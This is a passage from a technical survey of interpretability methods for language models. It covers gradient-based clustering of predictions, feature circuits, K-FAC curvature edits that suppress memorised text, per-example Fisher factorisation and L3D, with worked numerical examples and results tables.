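The evidence for harder behaviours is less clear. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and of how much of the computation a graph explains, but they handled the neurons crudely, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had tried the same gradient-based tracing with neurons instead of transcoders. Their results on the Dallas question suggest that tracing neurons this way would have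 done better than thresholding them, but they didn't compare the two methods on the same model.

SAEs may still be worth training for the labels people can give their features. Raters found features in Pythia-70M much more interpretable than neurons, but the "neurons" they rated were output coordinates, the same weak baseline that made neuron circuits appear so large. Arora and colleagues did not repeat the ratings with MLP neurons, so the gap in interpretability could also turn out to be smaller.

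## Grouping behaviours by their weight gradients

The weight gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss on one prediction changes fastest, and it is the easiest to compute of the directions that combine many weights. In the sparse feature circuits paper, Marks and colleagues began their agreement and occupation experiments with behaviours that people had chosen. To find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for, they also grouped a model's predictions automatically, in some runs by the similarity of their weight gradients, and then computed a feature circuit for each group.

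### Quanta discovery

The grouping method comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that models learn in discrete units called quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence, and that a model has either learned a quantum or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), then a model that has learned the first n has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. The smooth fall in loss as models grow could then be an average over many small jumps.

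Michaud and colleagues look for quanta in a real model by comparing the weight gradients for different predictions. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, changing that module's weights should affect both, so the two gradients should have similar entries for those weights. If it uses different modules, the gradients may barely overlap.

They took 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, choosing tokens that Pythia-70M predicted with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90 per cent. They left out many of the tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because these are very common and had clustered badly in early tests. For each remaining token they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the roughly 19 million weights in the attention and MLP layers, and scaled it to length one. The inner product of two scaled gradients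 ĝ and ĝ′ is the cosine of the angle between them, which they converted to a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − arccos(ĝ · ĝ′)/π

They then applied spectral clustering, which forms groups from a table of pairwise similarities, and asked for 400 clusters.

Many of the clusters, though not all, showed a coherent behaviour. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for the same kind of reason. A more abstract cluster contained number sequences, where the correct next tokens were different numbers. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes the results less favourably, saying they often don't correspond to interpretable skills. Michaud and colleagues inspected the clusters by hand but don't report how many were coherent, so it is hard to say which description is fairer.

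They also tested the method on a small network trained on 500 known subtasks, each of which was to tell whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, as the method requires. But the cluster sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.1, while the exponent for the true subtask frequencies was −1.4. In Pythia-70M the cluster sizes gave an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts from the way loss falls with model size. This rough agreement is weak support for the theory, because the method was off by 0.3 where the answer was known.

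A more serious problem for finding mechanisms is that the method puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that the model needs only one quantum to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on several quanta, if quanta exist at all.

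### A feature circuit for each cluster

Marks and colleagues applied the gradient method to 100,000 predictions. Spectral clustering would have needed a table of ten billion pairwise similarities, so they replaced it with k-means, which assigns each point to the group whose average is nearest. They also used a random projection to shorten each gradient from about 19 million numbers to 30,000. Each new number is a sum of randomly chosen entries of the gradient, about half with their signs reversed, and each entry appears in 32 of these sums on average.

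The projection works because it roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The random signs make unrelated terms cancel on average, so the expected inner product of two projected gradients is 32 times the original. This factor disappears when the vectors are scaled to the same length. For gradients spread over many weights, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√30,000, or 0.006.

As well as clustering predictions by weight gradients, they clustered them by the model's activations, by the activations of its SAE features, and by the estimated indirect effects of both, using 8,192 predictions each time. They then computed a feature circuit for each cluster, with zero as the patch value and the negative log-probability of the correct token as the metric m. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a behaviour or writing a prompt.

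They labelled two of these circuits by hand. The paper doesn't specify which clustering input produced the two clusters, so these clusters illustrate the whole approach and may not test weight gradients in particular.

One cluster contains sequences that go up by one, such as a list of instructions that has reached "Step 3" and continues with "Step". In its circuit, early features detect particular number tokens, such as "3", and later ones also respond to "iii" and "Three". General succession features in the layer 3 attention then map many numbers and letters to the next one in order, while narrow induction features each handle one number. One induction feature, for example, detects that "3" followed the same word earlier in the text and carries that "3" to the current position. The two kinds combine in layer 5, where the most active feature in the residual stream predicts "4" in lists such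 as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". The induction features appear even though Marks and colleagues had filtered out predictions that the model could make by copying. Their filter removes a prediction only if the correct token has already followed the same word, and "4" has not yet followed "Chapter" in this text.

The other cluster contains predictions of "to" before a verb. Its circuit has two separate mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both influence the output in layer 5, but they do not fully merge.

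The "to" cluster and the number-sequence cluster each looked like a single behaviour until Marks and colleagues examined their circuits. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, since clustering groups related predictions and a feature circuit can show that the model makes them in different ways. But each score in the circuit is an average over the whole cluster, so we can't tell from it whether the model uses both mechanisms on the same text or different mechanisms on different texts. For "to", the examples suggest that the model mostly uses different mechanisms on different texts, and a finer clustering might have separated them. For number sequences, the two kinds of feature work together, so assigning each prediction to a single cluster wouldn't separate them. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an open problem.

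### How a feature score follows from a weight gradient

The gradient used for clustering and the scores used for the circuit are closely related because both are computed from the negative log-probability of the correct token, which is the model's loss on that token.

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx for one token, and let d be the gradient of m with respect to y. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises yᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, which changes m by dᵢxⱼ times that amount. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore

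∇_W m = d xᵀ

where d xᵀ is the matrix with dᵢxⱼ in row i and column j.

Now take a feature that reads a direction v from the layer's input and writes a direction u to its output. Its activation is v·x, and it contributes (v·x)u to y. The matrix u vᵀ does the same thing, because (u vᵀ)x = (v·x)u. A matrix of this form has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding them up gives their inner product:

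⟨d xᵀ, u vᵀ⟩ = Σᵢⱼ dᵢxⱼuᵢvⱼ = (d·u)(v·x)

Attribution patching multiplies a feature's slope by the change in its activation. The slope is d·u, because raising the activation by 1 adds u to y. Zeroing the feature changes its activation by −(v·x). The score is therefore

ÎE = −(d·u)(v·x)

which is the same number with the opposite sign. The sign differs because the inner product estimates the effect of adding u vᵀ to the weights, while ablation takes it away.

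For example, let x = (2, 1), d = (1, −1), u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). The gradient matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and u vᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so their inner product is 2 + 1 = 3. The feature's activation is v·x = 3 and the slope is d·u = 1, so zeroing the feature changes m by about −3.

For a single token, zeroing the feature and subtracting u vᵀ from W both change y to y − (v·x)u, so the two interventions have equal exact effects as well as equal linear approximations.

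Unlike the simplified feature in this example, a real SAE feature has a constant added to what it reads, and the autoencoder then applies a ReLU. With a constant of −1, the activation in the example would be 2 and the feature's score −2. With a constant of −4, the feature would be inactive and its score zero. The weight score would be 3 in both cases. The constant and the ReLU keep most features inactive on most texts, and a fixed direction in weight space has no equivalent.

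The formula also gives a score for any u and v, including directions that the network doesn't use. Marks and colleagues get their directions from a trained dictionary. A method that works from the weights needs another way to find them, because the gradient d xᵀ is the product of two whole vectors and doesn't show how to split either into parts.

### When the effects at two tokens cancel

A layer applies the same weights at every token, so the weight gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens:

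∇_W m = Σₜ dₜxₜᵀ

This sum can hide a component that matters. Add a second token to the example, with the same input x but with d reversed to (−1, 1):

| Token | Activation v·x | Slope d·u | Weight score | Estimated effect of zeroing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 |

The feature has a substantial effect at each token, but its total weight score is zero. Every entry of the gradient matrix is also zero in this case, so no choice of u and v would reveal the effect.

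Standard backpropagation returns only the sum of the weight gradients over tokens, which loses each token's contribution. Software can keep the contributions separate by recording dₜ and xₜ for each token. Feature scores lose the same information when researchers add them over positions, as Marks and colleagues do for their clusters.

A total of zero is still a reasonable estimate of how removing u vᵀ from W would affect m, because the edit changes the layer's output at both tokens and the two effects on m roughly cancel. The total is misleading only as a measure of whether the model uses the component. Squaring the scores before adding them would prevent the cancellation, giving 9 + 9 = 18. Methods based on curvature have a similar advantage because they average squared gradients.

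### Why similar gradients can come from different mechanisms

The same algebra gives the similarity that quanta discovery relies on. If another prediction has input x′ and output gradient d′ at this layer, then

⟨d xᵀ, d′x′ᵀ⟩ = (d·d′)(x·x′)

The two predictions have similar gradients only if the layer receives similar inputs for both and similar changes to its output would reduce the loss. With x and d as before, x′ = (1, 1) and d′ = (1, 0) give an inner product of 1 × 3 = 3 and a cosine of 0.67. If x′ is (1, −2) instead, the inner product is zero because the two inputs are at right angles.

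The formula compares whole activations, not features. If all of a layer's inputs share a large component, perhaps one that only indicates that the text is English, x·x′ will be large even for unrelated predictions.

It also suggests why "They were excited to" and "They asked us to" might end up in the same gradient cluster. Near the output, d depends largely on the correct token, which is "to" in both cases. The inner product of two complete gradients is the sum of the inner products for each weight matrix, so agreement in late layers can outweigh differences in earlier ones. If two gradients are identical in layers that hold half of their squared length and orthogonal everywhere else, their cosine similarity is still 0.5. The same effect would explain why most of the clusters found by Michaud and colleagues contain predictions of a single token.

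Clusters of similar gradients have a more direct meaning in training, since training on one example in a cluster would help with the others. A small step of gradient descent on one example moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the example's gradient. This lowers the loss on another example, with gradient g′, by about η(g·g′). In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) use the same result with g averaged over all the training data to get how much each training step reduces the loss on a given example.

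Having similar weight gradients is related to sharing a mechanism, but it isn't the same. Michaud and colleagues clustered tokens that the finished model already predicted very well. For these tokens, the gradient shows how to reduce the little loss that remains, and the weights that would best do this need not be the ones the model mainly relies on. Following the gradients during training, while the loss is still falling, should better show what the model learned.

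### Grouping examples by how their loss fell

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, group examples by how their loss changes along particular directions in weight space as the model trains. For an example x, a direction b of length one, and weights θₜ and θₜ₊₁ saved at two successive points in training, the change in loss due to movement along b is approximately

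(b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

This again multiplies a slope by a change, as in attribution patching, but here the change is the one training made to the weights. If the slope of an example's loss along b is −0.5 and training moves the weights by 0.02 in that direction, the movement accounts for a change of −0.01 in the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a second-order correction, which made little difference in practice.

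Adding up these changes over training gives each example one curve per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the curves separately for each direction, so an example can belong to different groups along different directions. The method therefore doesn't assume one quantum per token. At each saved point, they choose the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature, at right angles to those already found. They discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.

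They first tested this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry. In 257 + 168, for instance, 7 + 8 makes 15, so the model has to add 1 to the tens digit. The table gives the highest percentage of carries in any cluster, and the percentage of clusters whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, by which time the overall loss has levelled off.

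| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a late bend |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on each digit | 51.4 | 0 |
| Loss change along single weights | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| Loss change along random directions | 90.2 | 3.1 |
| Loss change along high-curvature directions | 97.3 | 35.5 |

The first figure is close to chance. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds place about 50 per cent, so a cluster containing every tens and hundreds digit would score almost as well. Total loss separated the digits by position, but not by whether they had a carry. The best cluster from the high-curvature directions made that distinction, and it contained 74 per cent of the carries that the clustering had assigned to any group.

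The comparison favours methods that use many directions, because each direction produces its own clusters and the table reports the best of them. Random directions scored 90.2 per cent on carries, so splitting the loss change by direction seems to matter more there than choosing the directions well. Choosing them well matters much more for late bends, which random directions almost never revealed. Single weights did worse than random directions on both measures.

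For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe using one or two parts of speech. For example, one cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had one cluster of noun phrases that rename the noun before them and a second of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The loss on one cluster tended to rise when the loss on the other fell.

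The English results are weaker evidence than the arithmetic ones because nobody knows the correct groups in advance, and one describable cluster per direction is a lenient standard. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared their directions with random ones only on arithmetic, where random directions also did well at finding carries. They didn't remove any direction from a finished model to see which predictions got worse. Their clusters therefore show which examples improved together, but not which parts of the final weights the model uses for them.

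Saving the weights often enough and computing the curvature would both take a lot of resources for a large model. The directions may be a bigger limitation. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that each one could mix several concepts in superposition, as a neuron can, and that directions that aren't at right angles to one another might separate the concepts more cleanly.

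## Splitting weights by loss curvature

Training moves a model's weights until the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, so averaging weight gradients over a large body of text reveals little about the finished model. Averaging the squared gradients is more informative because positive and negative values can't cancel. This average measures the curvature of the loss, and researchers have used it to rank directions in a model's weights by how much the model's predictions depend on them.

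### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix describes how far a model's output probabilities move when its weights move. To compute it, researchers run the model on some text, draw a next token at random from the model's own predictions, and take the gradient g of that token's log-probability with respect to the weights. The matrix is an average over many texts and draws:

F = E[g gᵀ]

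For a small step δ in the weights, the outputs move by about

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ E[(g·δ)²]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The curvature along a direction of length one is therefore the average squared slope in that direction.

Suppose a model chooses only between "is" and "are", and raising one weight by 1 raises the log-odds of "are" by 1. If the two words are equally likely, the Fisher value for that weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and changing the weight by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125. If the model already gives "are" a probability of 99 per cent, the Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so predictions that the model is sure of add little to the matrix.

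The tokens come from the model's own predictions, so nobody needs to supply correct answers. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists the Fisher among several common approximations to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that defines the curvature of the loss.

### K-FAC

The full matrix F has a row and a column for every weight. One MLP matrix in Pythia-70M has 512 × 2,048 weights, so its block of F alone would have about 1.1 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with two small matrices that have about 4.5 million entries in total. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training by using curvature to rescale gradients.

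Take a layer y = Wx, and let d be the gradient of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to y. The weight gradient is d xᵀ, and its slope along the direction u vᵀ is (u·d)(v·x), the same product as in a feature's score. The curvature along u vᵀ is the average of its square:

E[(u·d)²(v·x)²]

If x and d are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[(u·d)²] E[(v·x)²] = (u·Gu)(v·Av), where A = E[x xᵀ] and G = E[d dᵀ]

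A measures how strong the layer's inputs are in each direction, and G measures how much changes to its output in each direction affect the predictions. The eigenvectors of each matrix are orthogonal and ranked by their eigenvalues. Pairing an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A gives a rank-one direction in the weights, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along that direction as the product of the two eigenvalues.

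For example, let x be (2, 2) or (1, −1), and let d be (2, 0) or (0, 1), with each value occurring half the time. Then A has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and G has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The table compares K-FAC's estimates with the true curvature in two cases. In the first, x and d vary independently. In the second, (2, 2) always occurs with (0, 1), and (1, −1) always occurs with (2, 0).

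| Reads | Writes | K-FAC | True, independent | True, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

K-FAC gives the same answer in both cases because A and G don't record which inputs occur with which gradients. In the paired case, K-FAC's top-ranked direction has no curvature.

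Real networks don't satisfy the independence assumption, since x and d both depend on the text. Martens and Grosse call the assumption "a major approximation" and doubt that it is exact under any realistic conditions, though it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher in a small network trained on handwritten digits. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) improves on the approximation by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors but measuring the average squared slope along each pair directly. In the example, this would give the true values in both cases.

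### Removing low-curvature directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to separate a model's ability to recite memorised text from its more general abilities. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose public training data let them find passages it could repeat word for word.

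Earlier research had associated memorised examples with high curvature. If a model has stored a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can spoil the model's recall of it. This is the curvature of the loss on one passage, which can be high even when the average over many texts is low. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest, its average is 0.001, far below that of a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorised text to depend on directions with low average curvature.

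Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of different examples. The paper describes them as largely cancelling, but squares can't cancel. Confidence may also contribute, because a model reciting a passage is nearly certain of each next token, and such predictions add little to the Fisher.

They computed A and G by running the model on about 20 million tokens from its training data. K-FAC here treats each token as a separate example, so a direction's scores at different tokens can't cancel.

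They then wrote each weight matrix W in terms of the eigenvector pairs:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

They kept the pairs with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 per cent of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero. In the two-by-two example, the total curvature is 12.5 and the first pair accounts for 64 per cent of it, so only that pair is kept. If W has rows (3, 1) and (2, 0), the edit changes them to (2, 2) and (0, 0).

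The edit to OLMo-2 7B changed two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The layers and the percentage were chosen by trying different settings on known memorised passages, so the method as a whole needs some examples of memorisation.

#### Effects on memorised text

In the main test, the model was given 64 tokens from its training data and had to produce the next 48 exactly. In a second test, it had to complete the last eight tokens of famous quotations that had not been used to choose the settings. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from memorised examples which individual weights to remove. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no data and ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The table gives the percentage of passages recited exactly and the perplexity on other text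 (lower means better prediction).

| Model and edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 1B, none | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |

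K-FAC suppressed unseen quotations far better than BalancedSubnet did, which is good evidence that different memorised passages depend on the same part of the spectrum. SVD, which doesn't measure curvature, did about as well as K-FAC in the 7B model, but K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1B model. All the edits made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The evidence for curvature is stronger in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10 per cent of its images. After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5 per cent of those images, down from 81.6 per cent. It labelled 66.5 per cent correctly, up from 10.5 per cent before the edit, compared with 58.9 per cent for SVD. The K-FAC edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

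#### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The edit to the 7B language model affected its other abilities very unevenly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia with a source in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
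| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

Merullo and colleagues summarise the results as a spectrum. The edited model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions with a source in the prompt, 74 to 86 per cent on facts from memory, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. It kept only about 40 per cent on multi-step arithmetic, below the range for mathematics. BalancedSubnet did much less damage to arithmetic and recalled facts, so editing a model to suppress memorised text doesn't have to cause losses this large.

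In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. This suggests a fault in the calculation rather than the reasoning before it. The edited model also lost more accuracy when recalling rarer kinds of facts. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent relative to the original, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

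The evidence that the edit improves reasoning is weaker. The gains are small, and in the printed example of better Boolean reasoning, the edited model reaches the right answer by mistake. It wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true, then combines this with "and False" to get false.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it needs for few other texts. Both would give low average curvature, so the edit's results don't show which is correct. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine new edits to low-curvature directions so that they do less harm. Such edits could still damage a rarely used ability, because it too could have low average curvature if the text used to estimate curvature contains few examples of it.

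The paper doesn't claim the edit removes memories permanently, because further training could bring them back. It also acknowledges that estimates of the lowest curvatures may be numerically unstable. Goodfire's summary for general readers, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, calls the method "not yet mature" and potentially heavy-handed.

### The same test with the exact Fisher

The basic result doesn't seem to come from K-FAC's errors. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact Fisher for each layer of a small image classifier whose training set included 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the classifier was nearly as accurate as possible on real images but recognised fewer than 30 per cent of the noise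 images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off separated them.

Curvature also depends on the data used to compute it, so it isn't a fixed property of the weights. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the real images wrong labels. Across the whole network, the top directions favoured the true labels only when the Fisher was computed on correctly labelled images. When the mislabelled images were included, the separation broke down, although some remained in individual layers. This may be less of a problem for language models if memorised passages make up a much smaller share of the text.

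They also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of this ability as they memorised the rules in the training set. Removing low-curvature directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance, but the same edit to the attention layer only made performance worse.

Low curvature doesn't always indicate memorisation. Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model in which some inputs are useful and others only help it memorise wrong labels. When a useful input varies too little, its direction also has low curvature and mixes with the directions used for memorisation, so removing those directions also removes useful information. Something similar could explain why the language model lost arithmetic and rare facts.

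### Keeping one matrix per example

Averaging curvature over all text ranks directions by how widely the model uses them, but doesn't show which behaviour each one supports. Suppose a direction handles subject-verb agreement and has a squared score of 9 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere. Its curvature is 0.009, so it ranks below a direction with a squared score of 0.04 on every token. A feature circuit for agreement would pick out the agreement direction's effect because it starts from agreement prompts and a measure of the model's verb prediction.

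An earlier method avoids this averaging. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, whose title stands for non-negative per-example Fisher factorization, compute a separate Fisher matrix Fᵢ for each example i. They then look for a shared set of directions hⱼ in the parameter vector such that

Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The coefficient wᵢⱼ indicates how much component j contributes to example i. An example can have several nonzero coefficients, whereas quanta discovery assigns each prediction to a single cluster. Matena and Raffel first scale every Fᵢ to the same size so that unusually sensitive examples don't dominate. The algorithm then alternates between updating the coefficients and the directions to reduce the squared error.

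The first experiments used BERT, an early Google language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. From 50,000 examples they extracted 512 components, and most seemed to have a recognisable pattern. One responded to pairs whose second sentence added a detail that the first didn't support, such as "eating fruit" after "eating". In a model that detects duplicate questions, another component responded to pairs that asked the same thing about different places.

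Matena and Raffel tested whether the directions mattered by moving the weights a short way along each one. For a component of typical selectivity, the BERT model's predictions changed about 7.6 times as much on the 128 examples with the largest coefficients as on random examples. They moved the weights both ways along each direction and reported the larger ratio, which somewhat inflates the figure. Still, the ratios were usually well above what one would expect if the top examples were simply more sensitive to any change in the weights.

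They also tested a transformer that they had compiled from a known program, so they knew which concepts it used. With 32 components, 30 had top examples that all shared at least one of those concepts. With 128 components, 92 did.

Using the components to repair a model was less successful. Matena and Raffel moved the weights along 48 components that seemed to represent mistaken rules, but only four of them raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

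Computing the exact Fisher for one example takes roughly one backward pass per possible output, which is manageable with three labels but not with a language model's whole vocabulary. In a later version, Matena and Raffel use random projections to approximate the sum over outputs. They report that this method finds more of the separate factors behind individual predictions than gradient clustering or sparse autoencoders do. They also tried a variant that needs less compute because it factorises only the gradient for the predicted output. It gave similar results when there were few possible outputs, but when there were many it mostly found the dominant factors behind the predicted output.

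Neither K-FAC nor per-example factorisation produces a graph of edges. K-FAC ranks directions in each weight matrix separately, so it can't show whether a direction in layer 23 supplies the input to one in layer 24. A component from the per-example method can span every layer, but it doesn't specify the order of the computation or which of its parts affect which others. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that moving the weights along a component doesn't prove that the model uses a particular algorithm. They suggest using the components to find behaviours, as Marks and colleagues did with gradient clusters, and then building circuits to explain those behaviours.

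## Splitting gradients into sparse directions in weight space

A weight gradient combines changes to every weight without showing which changes belong together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) solve a similar problem for activations by learning a dictionary of directions from many examples. Two methods from 2025 and 2026 do the same for gradients. Researchers use Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) to find which parts of a trained network are involved in processing different inputs, and Gradient Atoms to find what a model learned from different kinds of training documents. Both methods produce directions in weight space, which researchers can test by moving the weights along one direction and seeing which outputs change.

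### How L3D works

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start with the model's output on an input x. They measure its divergence D from a reference output y_r, which is the model's output on another input chosen at random. For networks that output plain numbers, D is a normalised squared error, and for networks that output probabilities it is the KL divergence. They hold y_r fixed and take the gradient of D at the trained weights θ₀:

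g = ∇_θ D(f(x; θ), y_r) at θ = θ₀

They then train two maps. The first turns the gradient into one coefficient cⱼ for each direction vⱼ. Only the largest coefficients are kept, and the second map uses them to rebuild the gradient:

ĝ = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ, summed over the coefficients kept

Training minimises the normalised error ‖g − ĝ‖/‖g‖, and every direction has length one. In every experiment, Chrisman and colleagues kept the largest tenth of the coefficients across a batch of inputs, so one input can use several directions and another none.

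Storing each direction as a full list of weights would take as much memory as the part of the model being decomposed, so L3D builds each direction from low-rank pieces. In the simplest case, the first map takes the inner product of a weight matrix's gradient, d xᵀ, and a rank-one matrix, u pᵀ. The resulting coefficient is (d·u)(p·x), the same product that gives an SAE feature's attribution score, apart from the sign. In a feature circuit, u and p come from a dictionary trained on activations, whereas L3D learns them from the gradients.

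*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that L3D's directions, unlike the parts found by other decomposition methods, don't have to add up to the model's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by projecting gradients onto parts that do add up to the weights.

### Why the reference is another sample's output

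An output's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. L3D therefore needs a different output as a reference. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output, the average output, and the output on a random sample. A uniform reference would favour directions that affect unusually high or low outputs. An average might not resemble anything the model produces, because averaging can remove correlations between outputs. A random sample's output avoids both problems but makes the gradients noisier. They thought the random sample was the most principled choice, though all three references seemed to work in early trials and were not rigorously compared.

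The formula for squared error shows another advantage. Leaving out the normalisation, and writing fₖ for the k-th output,

g = 2 Σₖ (fₖ(x) − y_r,ₖ) ∇_θ fₖ(x)

Suppose one output is 1 on this input, 0 on half of the other inputs and 2 on the rest. The average is 1, so with an average reference that output would contribute nothing to the gradient, even if the model used many weights to compute it. With a random reference, the output's contribution is multiplied by 2 or −2. These factors average to zero, but L3D decomposes each gradient separately, so they don't cancel. Chrisman and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over references when they measure how much an input uses a direction.

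An output that is the same for the sample and the reference adds nothing to the sum, just as a feature that is equally active on two paired prompts is left out of a feature circuit. With random references, L3D covers any difference between outputs. Chrisman and colleagues suggest using chosen pairs instead to isolate a particular behaviour, which would make the method more like sparse feature circuits.

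### Toy models with known circuits

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions. L3D found five rank-one directions, each containing the weights that encode and decode one feature. The encoding directions were nearly parallel to the network's own, though some had the opposite sign, which L3D can't determine. The reconstruction error was 19 per cent, which Chrisman and colleagues relate to interference between features that are active at the same time.

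In the first toy model, different features use largely separate weights. The second has ten inputs and computes weighted sums of them, so each output depends on several inputs and the circuits share weights. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues used these directions to estimate the coefficients of the sums, and the estimates closely matched the true values (r² = 0.92). This test provides stronger evidence than the first because L3D had to separate circuits that share weights.

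The third model has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group are active or inactive together. Given eight rank-three directions, L3D used one for each group and left two unused. When there were no spare directions, training often got stuck at a poor solution. The circuits should have rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well, possibly because active inputs were always between 0 and 1. For five independent, evenly distributed inputs in that range, a single direction accounts for 80 per cent of the average squared length. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to a circuit's true rank, at least in this model.

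The fourth model squares each of its five inputs, using four hidden layers and a GELU. L3D found a direction for each input, but with an error of 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to keeping only a tenth of the coefficients, which for five directions means an average of half a direction per sample. The error fell when they used more directions, but that also raised the number kept per sample, so it isn't clear which change helped.

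### Moving the weights along one direction

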